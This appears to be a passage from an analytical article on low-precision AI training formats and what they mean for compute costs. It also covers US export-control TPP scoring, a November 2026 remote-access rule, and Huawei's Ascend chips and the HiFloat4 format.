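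Epoch AI found that early users of low-precision training were often around or above the 90th percentile in training compute for their year. They included followers such as DeepSeek, which used FP8 in 2024, as well as the very largest developers. The most important gap in the sample is that OpenAI and others now disclose too little about training for their formats to be known.

If only the larger developer has a 1.59-fold speed-up during those years, a hundredfold lead in compute becomes a 159-fold lead until the smaller developer gets the same speed-up.

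### What a newcomer loses on older chips

The newest chips probably go first to companies that commit early, and a company that wants chips for a single three-month run has to take what is left. Small numbers of chips are easier to find. Vergnes, for example, rented eight B200s.

Rental prices for the same chip vary widely. The B300 price used so far, $10.85 an hour, comes from EconoTimes. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports a different index, which put the B300 at $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 in late November. The table shows what one yottaFLOP of training would cost at each price, and on an H100 at $2.95 an hour. These costs assume 40% utilisation in BF16 on both chips, NVIDIA's measured speed-ups for 8-billion-parameter models (1.30 for FP8 on the H100, and 1.32 for MXFP8 and 1.59 for NVFP4 on Blackwell),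 and no loss of quality.

| Chip and hourly price | BF16 | 8 bits | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.95 | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | not available |
| B300 at $7.19 | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $1.3 million |
| B300 at $10.85 | $3.0 million | $2.3 million | $1.9 million |

Training in 8-bit on rented H100s therefore costs little more than training in 4-bit on B300s, and may even cost less. The B300 is cheaper only if it rents for less than about $9 an hour. The rental price matters more than the number format. At the $2.90 an hour that Vergnes paid for B200s, for example, a yottaFLOP in BF16 would cost $0.8 million.

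A renter using H100s does need a larger cluster. Finishing one yottaFLOP in 90 days takes about 250 H100s in FP8 or 80 B300s in NVFP4. A 100-yottaFLOP frontier run would therefore take about 25,000 H100s instead of 8,000 B300s, and all 25,000 would have to exchange data fast enough to avoid sitting idle.

### Public recipes and expert code

Software is less of a barrier than it once was. NVIDIA publishes its 4-bit recipe and supports it in Transformer Engine, a free library that converts numbers between formats and manages their scales. DeepL, a translation company, used the same library to move its existing training code from BF16 to FP8. AMD has released its MXFP4 recipe as ALTO, but Wang and colleagues call it a research prototype and have not optimised its speed.

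Standard tools are slower than the best code, but in Hu's tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the fastest program also harmed quality the most. It is fairer to compare standard tools with his MXFP4 version that spreads outliers across neighbouring values before rounding. That version ran 1.98 times as fast as BF16 and ended with a loss gap of 2.11%. Under the earlier assumptions (a loss floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15), closing that gap takes 62% more compute, which leaves a net speed-up of 1.22. NVIDIA's library with four layers in BF16 has a net speed-up of 1.18 by the same method.

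So for this model, a team without specialists in GPU programming loses only about 3% after accounting for quality. Hu has also released his training code, so other teams don't have to write their own. They still need someone who can adapt it to a different model and notice when the rounding goes wrong. Training a mixture-of-experts model on thousands of chips would probably require more of that skill. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, had to write its own 4-bit multiplication program for Inkling 2 Small.

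### How American export rules score a chip

The United States requires licences to export advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The rules rate each chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

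A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls in the most restricted class. It can reach that score with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format. Its score is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. If its designers add an 8-bit mode that is twice as fast, the score in that mode is 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. A 4-bit mode that doubles the speed again also scores 4,000 × 4 = 16,000. The score stays the same because each mode halves the bits as it doubles the speed, even though the chip can now train a model faster.

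The score rises only when a shorter format increases speed by a larger factor than it reduces the number of bits. The original Blackwell runs 4-bit arithmetic at four times its BF16 rate, so it scores 40,000 in every format. Blackwell Ultra runs 4-bit arithmetic at six times its BF16 rate, which gives a score of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts a chip's highest score. It also uses the bit length of the longer number in a multiplication, so multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit values counts as 8-bit arithmetic.

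A fixed TPP limit therefore allows more training than it did when everyone used BF16. Based on the speed-ups measured so far, it allows 1.2 to 2 times as much, which is much less than the fourfold rise in the peak rate. A regulator who wanted to limit training itself would have to lower the threshold as low-precision methods improved.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import NVIDIA's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as stopping companies from getting round the existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements".

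According to a summary of the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

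Dividing 12 million by each chip's score shows how many chips a data centre can offer these customers without a licence. The last three columns give their combined peak rate in petaFLOPS. (The H100 figures are rounded.)

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | BF16 | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,000 | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | none |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 | 750 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
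| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The B200 is the best choice for a Chinese renter with a fixed TPP allowance. For the same TPP, it matches the H100 in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and adds 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 is a worse choice for anyone who trains in 8 bits, because its extra 4-bit speed uses up a third of the allowance.

In six months at 40% utilisation, 300 B200s could do about 4.7 yottaFLOP in BF16, or 7.5 with a 1.59-fold speed-up. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 yottaFLOP, and training V4-Pro took 9.7. One final run of that size might fit under the limit, but the experiments behind it, which use most of a developer's research computing, would not. The largest new models would barely fit in memory. At 18 bytes per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters needs 54 terabytes before it processes any text, and 200 B300s have 58 terabytes.

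People familiar with the matter told Reuters (via The Business Times) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers.

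Low precision could offset some of this. If the interval depended only on computing, a 1.59-fold speed-up would shorten a year to seven and a half months. A company already training in 8 bits would train about 1.2 times as fast after moving to 4 bits, which would shorten the year to ten months. But both speed-ups require chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic, and Moonshot would be losing access to those chips.

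Chips aren't the only cause of the delays. Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and one of the sources partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is right, the design helps the company far more than a shorter number format would.

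The rule also affects developers outside China. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer's parent company is American and the supplier reports the sale. A Brazilian company that wants to build a Blackwell cluster in Brazil therefore has to wait for its supplier to get a licence, while an American competitor can build one there without that wait. The rule may lower prices for developers who rent chips elsewhere, at least for a while. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and idle chips tend to become cheaper to rent.

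Licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) also limit a seller's direct shipments of a chip to China and Macau to at most half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

### Four-bit training on Huawei's chips

China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei is due to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters on 30 September 2026 in China and on 30 November in other countries, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Two successors, the 960DT and the 960PR, are due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is for training and for generating text. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that it will have 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as a B300, and 2.4 times the memory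 speed of the Ascend 950. Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit performance will be double what people had expected.

The best evidence on training comes from Huawei's own researchers. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 50 billion tokens each, using up to 512 Ascend 910B3 chips. They compared MXFP4 and NVFP4 with HiFloat4, a format Huawei designed for future chips.

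HiFloat4 scales numbers at three levels. Each block of 64 numbers has one 8-bit scale. Within the block, each group of 8 and each group of 4 has an extra bit that can double its scale. The scales take 8 + 8 + 16 = 32 bits per block, so the format uses (64 × 4 + 32) ÷ 64 = 4.5 bits per value, the same as NVFP4. But it covers a range of 69 doublings, compared with 22 for NVFP4 without its matrix-wide scale.

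| Model | MXFP4 loss gap | NVFP4 loss gap | HiFloat4 loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu, 1 billion parameters | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |
| Qwen3 mixture of experts, 30 billion | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |

The differences between HiFloat4 and NVFP4 are too small to separate from chance. It is clearer that HiFloat4 needs fewer corrections. On the smallest model, it reached a gap of 1.55% with no corrections, while MXFP4 reached 1.79% with three, and NVFP4 broke down without its matrix-wide scale. Corrections run in higher precision and take time, so a format that needs fewer could be faster in practice. NVFP4 was at some disadvantage here because Taghian and colleagues put nearly every linear layer in 4 bits, which NVIDIA advises against.

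A Chinese developer can't copy NVIDIA's recipe onto such a chip unchanged. Rounding gradients up or down at random helped training in MXFP4 but hurt it in HiFloat4, so each format needs its own tuning. That means more experiments for a company already short of computing power.

None of this shows that an Ascend chip trains faster in 4 bits. Taghian and colleagues wrote that no Ascend chip could yet run MXFP4 or HiFloat4 natively, so they simulated all three formats in BF16 and measured no speeds. Their runs were also short, and Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods often kept changing until well after 150 billion tokens. The rounding problem looks solvable on Huawei's hardware, and a timed run on a chip with native support would show how much of the peak rate training can reach.

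Huawei is catching up with NVIDIA in the number formats its chips support. If the Ascend 950 works as announced, Huawei will have added 8-bit arithmetic about four years after NVIDIA and 4-bit about two years after. But if 4-bit training speeds up both companies' chips by the same factor, NVIDIA will keep the relative lead it has in BF16.

### Whether scarcity makes short formats more valuable

There is a good argument that low precision helps most where chips are scarce. A company that export rules limit to 2,000 chips can't speed up training by buying more hardware, as OpenAI can, so a 1.3-fold speed-up is equivalent to 600 extra chips that it couldn't otherwise get. TPP limits strengthen the argument because they don't count most of the speed of short formats.

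Low precision could also widen the gap between companies, because the fastest formats come only with the newest chips, and companies short of chips usually have old ones. A B300 has 2.5 times the peak BF16 throughput of an H100. If the B300 trains in NVFP4, with a 1.59-times speedup over BF16, and the H100 trains in FP8, with a 1.30-times speedup, the advantage grows to 2.5 × 1.59 ÷ 1.30 = 3.1 times. Against an A100, which supports neither format, it grows from 8 times to about 13.

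The second argument fits Chinese developers' situation better, now that the November rule limits both how many chips they can rent and how new those chips are. Even so, most of the B300's advantage over the H100 doesn't depend on low-precision formats. Elsewhere, anyone with the money can rent Blackwell chips and download the software, and the gap in formats is closing on its own.
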